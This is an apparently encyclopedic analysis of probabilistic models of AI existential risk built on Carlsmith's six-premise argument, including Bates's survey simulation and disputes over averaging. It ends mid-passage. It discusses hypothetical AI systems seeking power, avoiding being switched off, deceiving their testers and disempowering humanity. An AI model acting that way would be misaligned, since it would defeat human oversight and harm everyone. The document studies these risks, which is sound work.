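# Quantitative AI risk models built on the six-premise power-seeking argument

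## The six-premise calculation and what later models did with it

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI systems destroy humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or a permanent loss of control over the future. This has never happened, so nobody can estimate its probability from past cases. People who want a number tend to break the event into steps, estimate the probability of each step, and multiply the estimates. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) took this approach and became the template for most of the models that followed. Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, divided one route to catastrophe into six premises, gave each a probability, and arrived at about 5% by 2070.

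Alex Bates, who has a background in health economics, found few alternatives in the archives of two online forums, the EA Forum and LessWrong. Bates looked for any account that laid out the steps to an AI catastrophe and put probabilities on them. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* reports a count of eleven: the 2021 report, and ten reviews of it whose authors gave their own probabilities without significantly changing the structure. Bates named that structure the "Carlsmith Model" to distinguish it from the particular numbers Carlsmith put into it.

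The route is misaligned power-seeking. A system is misaligned when problems with its objectives make it behave in ways its designers did not intend. It might seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. An agent that plans well will usually get further with more money, more computing capacity and no one able to switch it off. Carlsmith compares this with a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not work against the people cleaning it up, whereas a capable agent with the wrong objectives might.

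### APS systems and the six premises

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which are AI systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Advanced capability means that a system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, political or military strategy, and persuasion. Agentic planning means that it uses models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means that those models can represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over humans and the real-world environment.

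AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans, but it lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game board. A language model that writes a business plan on request isn't necessarily an agentic planner, because it may not be choosing its output to advance an objective. Carlsmith set the capability threshold below "superintelligence" or full human-level AI. Meeting the threshold is closer to a necessary condition for danger than a sufficient one, and he warns that some systems above it might pose little threat even in aggregate. Probability estimates for the later premises have to account for such systems.

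All six premises have the same deadline, 2070, which Carlsmith chose because many of his readers could expect to live to see whether the claims were right. Each premise after the first is conditional on all the earlier ones being true.

1. Timelines: it will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems.
2. Incentives: there will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Alignment difficulty: APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways, on any input they would encounter if deployed, will be much harder to build than APS systems that would do so but are at least superficially attractive to deploy anyway.
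4. High-impact failures: some deployed APS systems will encounter inputs on which problems with their objectives lead them to seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, causing, say, more than $1 trillion of damage between them (in 2021 dollars).
5. Disempowerment: some of this power-seeking will scale, in aggregate, until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity.
6. Catastrophe: this disempowerment will constitute an existential catastrophe.

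Carlsmith expects building a fully aligned system to be very difficult, but the third premise concerns only alignment in practice, on the inputs a system will in fact meet. Developers can influence those inputs by limiting what the system can do and where they use it. The trillion-dollar mark in the fourth premise is a rough gauge of "high-impact". For scale, Carlsmith puts the cost of Hurricane Katrina at about $160 billion and Chernobyl at about $770 billion, and cites an estimate of $16 trillion for Covid-19 in the United States.

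### From six numbers to 5%

Carlsmith's original inputs are point estimates, meaning single numbers with no spread around them. The last column below multiplies them in order.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 13.5% |
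| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% estimates account for most of the reduction in the total. On alignment difficulty, Carlsmith thought that strong selection against visible power-seeking during training might help a lot, and that ordinary testing would expose many problems unless a system was actively deceiving its testers. On disempowerment, he stressed that a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of humans losing control everywhere. He gave high-impact failures 65% because, if the second and third premises hold, developers are probably already building systems that are both dangerous and tempting to use, and some of the less cautious developers will use them. He left a 20% chance that the second premise fails, to cover a world in which collections of specialised systems do the work and there is little need for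 strategically aware planners. The timelines figure came from his own forecast, which the report does not argue for in detail, and he had not thought very much about the last premise.

Carlsmith regarded the product as a lower bound even on the risk from power-seeking AI before 2070, because someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or a system might seek power without meeting the APS definition. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. The calculation excludes catastrophes in which people misuse an AI that does what they want, and those from misalignment without power-seeking.

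In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to above 10%. Bates looked for the premise values behind the revision and found none published, and the premises Carlsmith changed can't be worked out from the new total alone. Going from 5.1% to 10% nearly doubles the estimate. Changing a single premise could do this only if the third or the fifth rose from 40% to about 78%. Raising both to 56% would have the same effect, as would many combinations of smaller changes. Later modellers who wanted six inputs therefore had to use the 2021 figures, borrow the reviewers' estimates, or collect new ones.

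Carlsmith's original 5% estimate was also uncertain. When he assigned low and high values to every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he reported that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

### What the multiplication assumes

The calculation is an application of the chain rule of probability. With the vertical bar read as "given", it is

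P(1 and 2 and … and 6) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × … × P(6 | 1, …, 5).

This formula holds for any six statements, however closely they depend on one another, so the common complaint that multiplying probabilities treats the steps as independent does not apply to it. If strong incentives also make reckless deployment more likely, the fourth probability should reflect that, because forecasters are supposed to estimate it assuming the first three premises are true.

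It is hard to imagine that the earlier premises are true, and Carlsmith acknowledges that people may not fully update on them and so may set the later probabilities too low. He also concedes that if forecasters avoid very high probabilities, adding premises will by itself lower the product. Critics call errors of this kind the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith replies that reducing an argument to one or two steps is also risky, because it can hide how many things have to happen.

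As a partial check, he compressed the argument to three premises. He kept 65% for timelines, removed the incentives premise and put alignment difficulty at 35%, and gave 20% to everything from deployment through to catastrophe. The product is 4.6%. It should be no lower than the six-premise figure, because the short version drops a requirement, but the difference of half a percentage point is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. The agreement is only mildly reassuring at best, since the same person produced both sets of numbers and, as he admits, was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

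### Simulations, averages and graphs

Most of the later models replace the point estimates with distributions to represent second-order uncertainty, or uncertainty about what a probability should be. They usually do this with Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each premise from its distribution, multiplies the six values, records the product, and repeats this thousands of times. Bates ran 5,000 rounds in a spreadsheet. The modeller then chooses how to summarise the resulting spread of answers.

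Sampling each premise separately does assume independence, here between a forecaster's opinions on different premises. Suppose that one forecaster gives 90% to both alignment difficulty and disempowerment, and another gives 10% to both, and leave the other premises aside. Their products are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. A simulation that draws the two premises separately will also combine one forecaster's view of alignment with the other's view of disempowerment. This gives four equally likely products, 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%, which average 25%. The chain rule doesn't require this mixing, which lowers the average by 16 percentage points in this example. Carlsmith had tried some sampling in Guesstimate, a spreadsheet tool for uncertain quantities, and noted that it narrowed his range a little but didn't capture certain correlations.

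The same four products show why the choice of summary matters. Their mean, the sum divided by four, is 25%, but their median, the value in the middle, is 9%. Products of uncertain numbers tend to look like this, with many small results and a few large ones that pull the mean up. Medians have a further oddity, in that multiplying the median for each premise need not give the median of the overall answer. A group of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting, gave premise values whose medians multiply to about 0.2%, while the group's figure for all six premises together was 1%, as Carlsmith reported in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

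Influence diagrams also recur in these models. They show variables as nodes, with arrows from each variable to the ones calculated from it. The diagram for the plain six-premise chain has six nodes with arrows running into a seventh, their product. Influence diagrams are mainly useful in larger models, where readers can use them to find an assumption without going through the formulas.

A Bayesian network looks similar, but each node has a table giving its probability for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. Unlike simple multiplication, these tables let evidence about one node change the probabilities of the others, including those earlier in the chain. For example, Carlsmith's numbers give a 20.8% chance that the first three premises all hold. If 2070 arrives without a trillion-dollar failure, and the network counts the fourth premise as false whenever an earlier one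 is, that chance falls to about 8%.

### Which models reuse the chain

Many authors cite the 2021 report, but far fewer build on its structure. A model reuses the chain if it computes its result from a sequence of conditional steps recognisably derived from Carlsmith's, even if it splits, merges, drops or adds premises. A model that takes the headline 5%, or the later 10%, as a single input does not reuse the chain, because its result would be the same for any six premises with the same product.

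Some related works help show what counts as a quantitative model built on the six premises. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) has an appendix that sets its claims beside the six premises and notes that the two are closely related but not identical. A comparison table is not a calculation, so it does not qualify on its own. Carlsmith's abridgement, which he announced in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* and prepared for an Oxford University Press collection, restates the argument at less than half the length. *AI Probability Trees* is a borderline case because it presents all six premises as an interactive tree but uses the original numbers, which Carlsmith no longer fully endorses, according to the accompanying text.

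The test matters most for cost-effectiveness models that compare AI risk with other causes, such as the cross-cause model from the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Such a model can include a probability of AI catastrophe that was not derived from any premises, and readers can check this only in the model's documentation.

The main models that start from the chain, in order of date, are these:

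- Alex Bates, 2022: a spreadsheet simulation that draws its premise values from a survey of 42 people.
- Alex Bates again, in a companion essay: a model with uncertain dates for both catastrophe and a solution to alignment, which can arrive in either order.
- The MTAIR project (Modeling Transformative AI Risks), 2023: an interactive influence diagram in the modelling program Analytica, with adjustable weights for different experts and for arguments from outside the chain.
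- V. J. Meyer's AMTAIR, a later thesis project: software that uses language models to extract Bayesian networks from written arguments.

There are also short programs, including a few lines of Python that pick a random probability between 10% and 90% for each of the six premises and multiply the six together.

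## A simulation from a survey of 42 people

Bates built a spreadsheet model for an essay contest on AI risk held by the Future Fund, a philanthropic funder. The contest was about the chance of an existential catastrophe once someone has invented artificial general intelligence (AGI). The fund's central estimate of this chance was 15%. Bates uses "AGI" more or less interchangeably with Carlsmith's "APS systems".

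Carlsmith's chain estimates a different probability, because it includes the chance that nobody builds such systems and only covers the period up to 2070, so Bates could not simply reuse the numbers from the 2021 report and its ten reviews. He had found no other complete models. Well-known works by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2014) did not qualify because neither assigns probabilities to steps. Forum members pointed him to about twenty estimates of single steps, mostly in a database compiled by Michael Aird, but few of them fitted the contest question. He therefore collected new estimates with a survey.

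### Changes to the chain

The new chain starts after the invention of AGI, which amounts to setting Carlsmith's timelines premise to 100%. It also drops the 2070 deadline for the catastrophe. The other five premises stay, in simpler wording. Bates added a new step between alignment difficulty and high-impact failures: that nobody deliberately gives the AGI a task that would be catastrophic for humanity.

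The extra step distinguishes an out-of-control catastrophe, in which an AI acts against human intent, from an in-control one, in which it does what somebody wants, such as waging a genocidal war on a country's orders. Bates wanted to separate the two because they require different funding strategies, and he thought Carlsmith's chain combined them.

That reading is questionable, since Carlsmith's fourth premise already requires the AI to seek power in unintended ways. The survey's version of that premise is looser, because it concerns an AGI meeting inputs that "give it the power to cause a lot of damage" and doesn't mention intent. This wording doesn't exclude misuse, so the new step has to.

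Respondents put the chance that nobody assigns the AGI a catastrophic task at 62.5% on average, given the earlier steps. Without this factor, the survey averages would multiply to about 30% instead of 18.7%. A low estimate of out-of-control risk can reflect fear of misuse as well as confidence in safety, because somebody who was almost certain that people would use AGI to destroy humanity should give a very low answer at this step.

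The calculation also treats the two kinds of catastrophe as mutually exclusive. If there were many AGIs, one could follow a murderous order while another escaped control. Bates acknowledges that his model assumes only one AGI is ever invented.

### The survey and its answers

Bates invited readers of the EA Forum, LessWrong and the blog Astral Codex Ten to take part. He mistakenly left out the AI Alignment Forum, a more specialised site. Forty-two people responded, and 14 described themselves as experts, either fully or marginally.

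The table gives the averages from the PDF version of the essay. Each step is conditional on the ones above it.

| Step or estimate | All 42 respondents | 14 self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems much harder to build at first than misaligned but attractive ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
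| The AGI meets high-impact inputs | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Its power-seeking scales until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six steps | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Overall risk, asked directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The two groups disagree most about disempowerment. The 57.0% figure includes the experts' answers. Without them, the average for the other 28 people is about 46%, if everyone answered the question. Non-experts thought humanity had roughly even odds of stopping a misbehaving AGI, while experts thought it had about one chance in four.

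In the table, this step explains a little more than half of the difference in overall risk, less than the "almost all" that Bates attributes to it. Replacing the 57.0% in the first column with the experts' 75.9%, with everything else unchanged, raises the product from 18.7% to 24.9%, compared with the experts' 29.6%. Most of the remaining difference comes from the step on deliberate misuse, which the experts thought less likely.

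Bates had no special training in survey design and lists several flaws in the questionnaire. The most serious was that it didn't specify how to treat other existential catastrophes. Some respondents assumed that nothing else would destroy humanity first and others allowed for the possibility, so he expected the answers to be slightly too high on average. Respondents also understood "alignment" in different ways. The form accepted only single numbers, not distributions, so some respondents could not express their views, for example that a probability was either very high or very low.

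The contest assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, while the survey let people choose any date. Seven respondents expected it after 2070 and three in 2070 exactly. Bates found no significant difference between the early and late groups and kept all respondents in the analysis.

He made few corrections to the data. About a third of respondents typed "50%" where the form required "50", and a validation question caught these errors. He also changed answers of 100% to 99% and answers of 0% to 1%, because his method converts probabilities to odds, and certainty has no finite odds. He left answers such as 99.9% unchanged, so they express more confidence in the final data than answers that were originally 100%.

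### Drawing answers at random

Bates took his sampling method from Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018). The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between the huge number of places where alien civilisations could arise and the lack of any sign of them. Researchers often estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors such as the rate of star formation and the fraction of stars with planets. They usually enter a single best guess for each.

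Sandberg and colleagues use an invented example to show what those best guesses leave out. In it, the chance of intelligent life arising at a star is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Multiplying the nine midpoints, which are all 0.1, gives a chance of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 inhabited ones, and the chance that it contains none is about 4 in 10^44. If a computer instead draws each factor at random from its range, more than 21% of the simulated galaxies have no inhabited stars. The average is still 100 per galaxy, because a smaller number of galaxies with many inhabited stars makes up for the empty ones.

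"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gathered dozens of published estimates for the factors in the Drake equation. It picked one published value at random for each factor, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times. It calls each product a synthetic point estimate because the values may come from different authors. These estimates had a mean of 53 million civilisations and a median of 100, but 30% of them were below one.

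Bates used survey answers instead of published values. In each of his 5,000 rounds, the spreadsheet picked one answer at random for each of the six questions, regardless of who gave it, and multiplied the six answers to get a simulated level of risk.

An invented draw of 99%, 80%, 60%, 90%, 60% and 95% gives a risk of about 24%. If the fifth answer is 10% instead, the risk falls to about 4%. Later answers can't raise the total, because none can exceed 100%. Bates regards this as the key to the whole result. In his own example, four answers of 60% followed by one of 10% bring the total down to about 1%.

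Low answers were fairly rare in the survey. According to a count he later gave readers, ten of the 42 respondents put at least one step below 10%, giving 19 such answers in total. Because sampling mixes different people's answers, 19 low answers among roughly 250 should put at least one in 37% or more of the simulated chains, compared with 24% of the respondents' own chains. Bates calls the method "incredibly brittle" when the quantities in the chain depend on one another.

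### The 1.6% result and the runs that test it

The headline figure is a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AGI, which is the geometric mean of odds across the 5,000 simulated results. Calculating this mean involves dividing each probability by one minus that probability to get odds, multiplying all the odds together, taking the 5,000th root, and converting the result back to a probability. Bates used a close approximation because his computer could not take a 5,000th root.

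He put more weight on the distribution. Roughly 51% of the simulations had a risk below 3%, including about 38% in his lowest risk category, so he concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is under 3%. He chose that threshold because the Future Fund had named 3% as a figure that would make it change direction. About 5% of the simulations had a risk of 50% or more.

A majority of 51% is very thin, and it disappeared in both sensitivity analyses he had planned. The first used only the 14 self-described experts. The second used the estimates of Carlsmith and his reviewers, with the probability of AGI set to 100% and the odds on the other premises multiplied by 1.5. Only about 35% to 40% of the simulations in these two runs were below 3%. The expert run had the highest geometric mean, followed by the adjusted Carlsmith run and then the main result.

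The factor of 1.5 has, in Bates's words, "no methodological justification". He used it because it brings the overall risk up to the Future Fund's estimate. In Carlsmith's own figures, for example, it turns a probability of 40%, or odds of 2 to 3, into even odds, or 50%. Applying it to all five premises after timelines raises their product from 7.9% to 15.2%. As expected, then, the mean of this run was close to the fund's 15%. The run does show that a skewed distribution also appears with estimates from people who had reviewed the report in depth.

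Bates also made three checks on the method:

- He ran the reviewers' original estimates through it, including the 2070 deadline. Low-risk results again far outnumbered high-risk ones.
- He replaced the disagreement between people with tiny random changes, of at most 1%, to Carlsmith's own figures. The results stayed close to Carlsmith's point estimate, so the wide spread in the main run comes from the survey answers and is not an artefact of the sampling.
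- He merged premises that might be redundant, such as disempowerment and catastrophe, to leave four. Very low results became less common, but the geometric mean hardly moved.

The last check is weaker than it looks. Bates merged premises by multiplying each person's answers to them. The ordinary geometric mean of a product is the same however its factors are grouped, and for small probabilities the geometric mean of odds behaves almost the same way, so merging premises was bound to leave the estimate roughly unchanged. Testing whether redundant premises pushed the total down would require a new survey with fewer questions.

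A later run changed the headline estimate much more. At a reader's suggestion, Bates dropped the lowest and highest tenth of the answers to each question, about four at each end, and the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%. Only the answers on disempowerment still differed by a factor of ten or more. The headline estimate therefore depends heavily on a few very low answers to each question, and nobody has checked whether these came from careful sceptics or from people who misunderstood the form.

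### Why the table multiplies to 18.7%

The arithmetic mean of the 5,000 simulated results was 9.65%, about half the 18.7% from multiplying the averages in the table. This looks like a mistake, because when the draws are independent, the mean of the products should equal the product of the means, apart from small random differences.

A footnote in the EA Forum version of the essay gives the explanation. The PDF labels the figures only as averages, but they are geometric means of odds, and multiplying six of them gives the 18.7%.

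The geometric mean of odds gives near-certain answers a lot of influence. For example, answers of 50%, 99% and 99% have an arithmetic mean of 82.7% and a geometric mean of odds of 95.5%. If the last answer changes to 99.99%, the arithmetic mean rises only to 83.0%, but the geometric mean of odds rises to 99.0%. Bates prefers the second method because it treats 99.99% as far more confident than 99%. Many of his respondents were close to certain about individual steps, so this method also produced higher averages for the table.

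When a reader asked Bates to redo the calculation with arithmetic means, he got a product of 9.74%. He attributed the remaining gap from 9.65% to unanswered questions. Chance is enough to explain it, since the mean of 5,000 results this widely spread typically varies by about 0.2 percentage points between runs.

The same survey thus yields four totals:

| Method | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
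|---|---|---|
| Average each step, then multiply | 9.74% | 18.7% |
| Multiply random draws, then average the products | 9.65% | 1.6% |

Bates presents the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% as the effect of adding uncertainty to a naive estimate. The first column shows that sampling alone does not change the arithmetic mean. In the second column, the difference comes from whether the forecasts are averaged before or after the premises are multiplied. For the two forecasters who gave 90% and 10% to both of two premises, each premise has a geometric mean of odds of 50%, and multiplying these gives 25%. The four possible products are 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%, and their geometric mean of odds is 12.5%. The gap is wider for a longer chain with more extreme answers. There is a separate dispute over which of the four totals best expresses the group's view.

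The footnote also affects one of Bates's arguments for the quality of the data. He considered the answers consistent because the product of the steps, 18.7%, was close to the 23.2% that people gave when asked for the overall risk directly. But 18.7% is a product of group averages, so it is weak evidence that individuals were consistent. Bates later multiplied each respondent's own six answers and took the geometric mean of odds of the results, which was 2.3%. That is a tenth of the average direct answer under the same kind of averaging. A few tiny products pull this figure down, but it does not support the claim that people's overall estimates matched their answers to the six steps.

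### Comparing "safe" and "dangerous" worlds

Bates also wanted to know which step would be most useful to learn about. He called simulated worlds "safe" if their risk was below 3% and "dangerous" if it was above 35%. For each question, he plotted the answers from safe worlds alongside those from dangerous ones. If the two curves have the same shape, knowing the answer to that question does little to help distinguish safe worlds from dangerous ones.

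The curves for incentives nearly coincide because almost everyone thought the incentives would be strong. The curves for alignment difficulty differ. Many safe worlds had an answer of 20% or less, and Bates observed that almost no dangerous ones did. No dangerous world could have had such an answer, because a product of probabilities is never larger than its smallest factor. A total above 35% therefore requires all six answers to be above 35%, and any dangerous worlds that appear below 35% must come from the smoothing of the curves.

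He judged that the two most informative steps were deliberate misuse, with a dividing line at about 60%, and disempowerment, with a dividing line at about 50%. He set misuse aside because an AI that kills people on orders is no less of a disaster. That left disempowerment, which he described as whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take over.

The two versions of the essay differ on the best early sign of which kind of world we live in. In the PDF, the summary gives the ease of alignment, although the analysis supports containment. In the EA Forum version, the summary gives containment, but the conclusion still gives alignment.

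Bates warns that the curves are easy to misread because safe worlds are much more common than dangerous ones. In the chart on the EA Forum, 7.6% of the simulated worlds were dangerous (above 35%) and about 51% were safe (below 3%). If an answer turned up three times as often in dangerous worlds as in safe ones, a simulated world with that answer would still be more than twice as likely to be safe as dangerous.

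He also suggests that if humanity had at least a 60% chance of containing a hostile AI, we would very likely be in a safe world. The table gives reason to doubt this. A 60% chance of containment means a 40% chance of disempowerment, which makes the total about 13% if the other five steps are at their averages for all respondents. The chance of disempowerment would have to fall to about 9% for the total to reach the 3% line. Many of the simulated safe worlds are safe because of a low answer at another step.

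Each simulated world is a combination of opinions, so a step stands out in the comparison mainly when people disagree widely about it. The comparison is good for finding such disagreements, but it doesn't show that research on containment would settle the disagreement, or that such research would be easier than work on alignment.

### What a self-selected sample can show

The respondents were self-selected readers of three sites where AI risk is a common topic, and the response rate is unknown. The experts are an even more selective group, and Bates notes that people who find AI worrying are the most likely to become experts on it. The gap between the 57.0% and the 75.9% may therefore be due as much to this selection as to what experts learn from studying AI risk.

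Larger surveys take several steps to limit this problem. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the group wrote individually to every author it could contact from a set of top publication venues, kept the topic vague in the invitation, and paid people to respond. Its staff also listened to test respondents think aloud about what the questions meant. Similar testing might have caught the confusion over "alignment" in Bates's survey.

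Some people decline even surveys that take these precautions. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to one of its surveys, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he read the questions and declined because he thought many of them were written from the perspective of people worried about existential risk. An open invitation on forums partly devoted to existential risk will probably miss even more people who share his view.

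Missing sceptics would make the averages for each step too high. They would distort the 1.6% even more, because the geometric mean is very sensitive to low answers. Adding a few people who thought one step very unlikely could push it well below 1%, and removing the lowest and highest answers raised it to about 7%.

Bates describes 1.6% as what "AI-interested rationalists" believe once one corrects for the skewed distribution of risk, but he told readers that almost every participant had put the overall risk higher. The sample can support narrower findings, such as that nearly all 42 participants expected strong incentives to build AGI and that they disagreed widely about containment. The 5,000 simulations add no information about anyone else. Calculating all of the roughly 5.5 billion possible combinations of six answers from 42 people would remove the random variation between runs, but not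 the uncertainty from having asked only 42 people.

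## Does uncertainty about the premises lower the risk?

Bates offered his 1.6% as an example of a general rule. He argued that when people are very unsure about the steps in a chain, "means are misleading", and multiplying single best guesses tends to overestimate the risk. If he is right, the same correction applies to every model built on Carlsmith's premises, and greater uncertainty about those premises lowers the estimated risk. Several readers of the essay disagreed, as did the MTAIR team, who built an interactive version of the chain the following year. Much of the dispute is about which average of an uncertain probability a person should act on.

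### Why the median falls and the mean does not

Let x and y be uncertain values for two premises, and write E[x] for the mean of x. The covariance of x and y measures whether they tend to be high or low together. It is the mean of the product of their distances from their own means:

cov(x, y) = E[(x − E[x])(y − E[y])].

Multiplying out the brackets gives E[xy] − E[x]E[y] − E[x]E[y] + E[x]E[y]. The last two terms cancel, and rearranging the rest gives

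E[xy] = E[x]E[y] + cov(x, y).

If x and y are independent, their covariance is zero, and the mean of the product is the product of the means. The spread of x and y does not appear in the formula, so widening it around fixed means does not change the mean of the product. The result extends to six premises because the product of the first two can be treated as a single quantity and multiplied by the third, and so on.

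Suppose each of six premises is equally likely to have a probability of 90% or 30%, independently of the others. There are then 64 equally likely combinations.

| Premises at 90% | Combinations | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.07% |
| 1 | 6 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 15 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 20 | 2.0% |
| 4 | 15 | 5.9% |
| 5 | 6 | 17.7% |
| 6 | 1 | 53.1% |

The mean risk is 4.7%. Giving every premise a flat 60% produces the same result, since 0.6 to the sixth power is 4.7%. The median is only 2.0%, and the geometric mean of odds is about the same. The seven combinations in the last two rows make up only 11% of the cases but contribute just over half of the mean.

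The median falls because it roughly follows the product of the factors' geometric means, which shrink as the spread increases. The geometric mean of 90% and 30% is 52%, and six factors of 52% multiply to 2.0%.

The MTAIR project showed the same effect with Carlsmith's original inputs. It held the median of each premise fixed and added more and more spread around it on the log-odds scale. With no spread, the risk was 5%. At the largest spread on the chart, the median risk was about 0.75% and still falling, while the mean risk was nearly flat. The mean dipped slightly because the project had fixed the medians of the inputs, not their means. Spreading out a probability on this scale pulls its mean towards 50%, and four of Carlsmith's six estimates are above that. When the means of the inputs are fixed instead, the mean risk doesn't change.

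### Premises that rise and fall together

In practice, the covariance is unlikely to be zero. For the two forecasters described earlier, it is 0.16, the gap between the 25% from separate draws and the 41% from their own products. In the six-premise example, the mean risk rises from 4.7% to 26.6% if the premises are either all at 90% or all at 30%.

A person's uncertainty about one premise can be correlated with their uncertainty about another. Someone who discovered that advanced AI was much more capable than expected would probably raise their estimates for both alignment difficulty and disempowerment. Their uncertainty about the two premises is then positively correlated, and sampling each one separately makes the mean risk estimate too low. This correlation is separate from the dependence between events, which conditional probabilities already take into account.

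Bates looked for such correlations in his survey and found more than chance would produce, mostly involving the question on alignment difficulty, but he judged them too weak to threaten his conclusions. Another of his calculations suggests a larger effect. The arithmetic mean of the respondents' own six-step products was about 17.3%, compared with 9.65% in the simulation, though unanswered questions may account for part of the gap. Bates estimated that his method could be lowering the result by around half, which he thought tolerable when people disagree by factors of ten or more. That reasoning holds for the shape of the distribution, but the difference between 10% and 17% is large for a funder choosing how much to spend.

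One reader illustrated the problem with two imaginary forecasters. Aida gives each of six steps a 10% probability, which makes her overall risk one in a million. Bjorn gives each step 99%, which makes his 94%. The arithmetic mean of their overall risks is 47%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 0.4%. Drawing each step's probability at random from the two forecasters gives a mean of 2.6%, although neither has an overall estimate near that. Bates preferred the 0.4% because the 47% treats Aida's one in a million as if it were about 1%. But someone who thinks Aida and Bjorn are equally likely to be right should put the risk of catastrophe at 47%.

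The MTAIR model also draws its premises independently. The MTAIR paper acknowledges that the covariances are probably not zero and that the model cannot represent them.

### Counting aliens and placing bets

Adding uncertainty changed the answer to the Fermi paradox, but the MTAIR report explains why that result doesn't carry over to AI risk.

Sandberg and colleagues asked how likely it is that no other detectable civilisation exists in the galaxy. The answer depends on how much of the distribution for the number of civilisations lies below one. Allowing more uncertainty about the factors in the Drake equation puts more of the distribution below one, even if the mean stays in the millions.

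Carlsmith's chain produces a probability, so the overall chance of catastrophe is the arithmetic mean of the risk in each possible world, weighted by the chance of living in that world. A reader of Bates's essay illustrated this with an election. If someone is 40% sure that a candidate has a 70% chance of winning and 60% sure that the chance is 45%, then for betting purposes the chance is 55%. The bet would be the same if the two possibilities were more extreme but still averaged 55%.

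The same reader applied this reasoning to Bates's own distribution, which gives a 7.6% chance that the risk is above 35%. Those cases alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7%, to the overall probability of catastrophe. The headline figure of 1.6% is below this minimum, so it can't be the probability of catastrophe that the distribution implies.

### Whether to pool the odds

Ross Rheingans-Yoo wrote the longest argument for using the arithmetic mean in the comments on the essay. He worked at the FTX Foundation, the Future Fund's parent organisation, but had no role in the contest.

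His first example used a fair coin to decide which of two biased coins to flip next. One lands heads 99% of the time and the other 1%, so the chance that the second flip is heads is 50%. But the geometric mean of the two probabilities is 9.9%, and the same calculation gives 9.9% for tails, so the two results don't add up to 100%.

Bates pointed out that he had averaged odds, not probabilities. Odds of 99 to 1 and 1 to 99 average to even odds, so his method gives the right answer here. Rheingans-Yoo agreed that this was an improvement and offered a less symmetrical example. A player flips two coins and wins only if both land heads. One coin is fair. The other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and the player can't tell which, so the chance of winning is either 1% or 49%.

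The arithmetic mean is 25%, and the geometric mean of odds, converted to a probability, is about 9%. (Rheingans-Yoo gave 9.85%, which is the odds before conversion.) If a win pays the player $80 and a loss costs $20, the game is worth an average of $5 a round at 25%, but appears to lose about $11 a round at 9%. A player who relied on the geometric mean would turn down a profitable bet.

Bates had reasons for pooling the odds. Forecasters often combine several people's predictions of the same event by averaging odds, and defenders of this method say it has scored better than the arithmetic mean on complex questions. They add that extreme opinions can also skew the arithmetic mean, since if one person in ten says 90%, the group's average is at least 9%, whatever the other nine think. Bates described his preference for pooled odds as weak and thought the choice depended on whether the 5,000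 simulated results were more like forecasts or outcomes.

Rheingans-Yoo accepted pooling forecasts. He proposed combining the experts' estimates of each parameter with geometric means, building a distribution for each parameter, and then taking the arithmetic mean of the final distribution. Pooling the survey answers to each question with geometric means, before adding any spread, gives the 18.7% in Bates's table.

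On the narrower question of betting odds, Rheingans-Yoo has the better argument. Nobody made the 5,000 simulated forecasts, so the record of pooled forecasts has little bearing on them. Bates also describes them as worlds we might live in, so they count as outcomes by his own test. The choice of mean was decisive for the contest. Bates noted that the Future Fund had error bars of 7% to 35% around its estimate, a range that includes the arithmetic mean of 9.65% but is far above the geometric mean of 1.6%.

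### What the spread is good for

Bates cared more about the distribution than about any average, and here he had a stronger case. He told one reader to imagine buying a house in an area where some homes have faulty wiring. The estate agent puts the risk of fire at 10% a year. A builder then explains that the risk is 50% for houses wired by an electrician called Smith and about 1% for all the others. The owner of a Smith house should rewire it or sell, and the other owners can save money on insurance.

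The agent's 10% is still correct for anyone who doesn't know who did the wiring, provided that Smith worked on about 18% of the houses. An insurer who doesn't know either should base the premium on it. The spread is useful when it is possible to find out more, because it shows how much a visit from the builder could be worth. The MTAIR report similarly argues that uncertainty about a probability indicates how far new information might move it, but that one can use just the mean when making a decision.

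Bates went further and suggested that a distribution full of low-risk worlds should change how funders spend their money. Rheingans-Yoo replied that the same overall risk can be divided into worlds in many ways. He described three versions of a 10% chance of drawing a dangerous ball from a set of urns:

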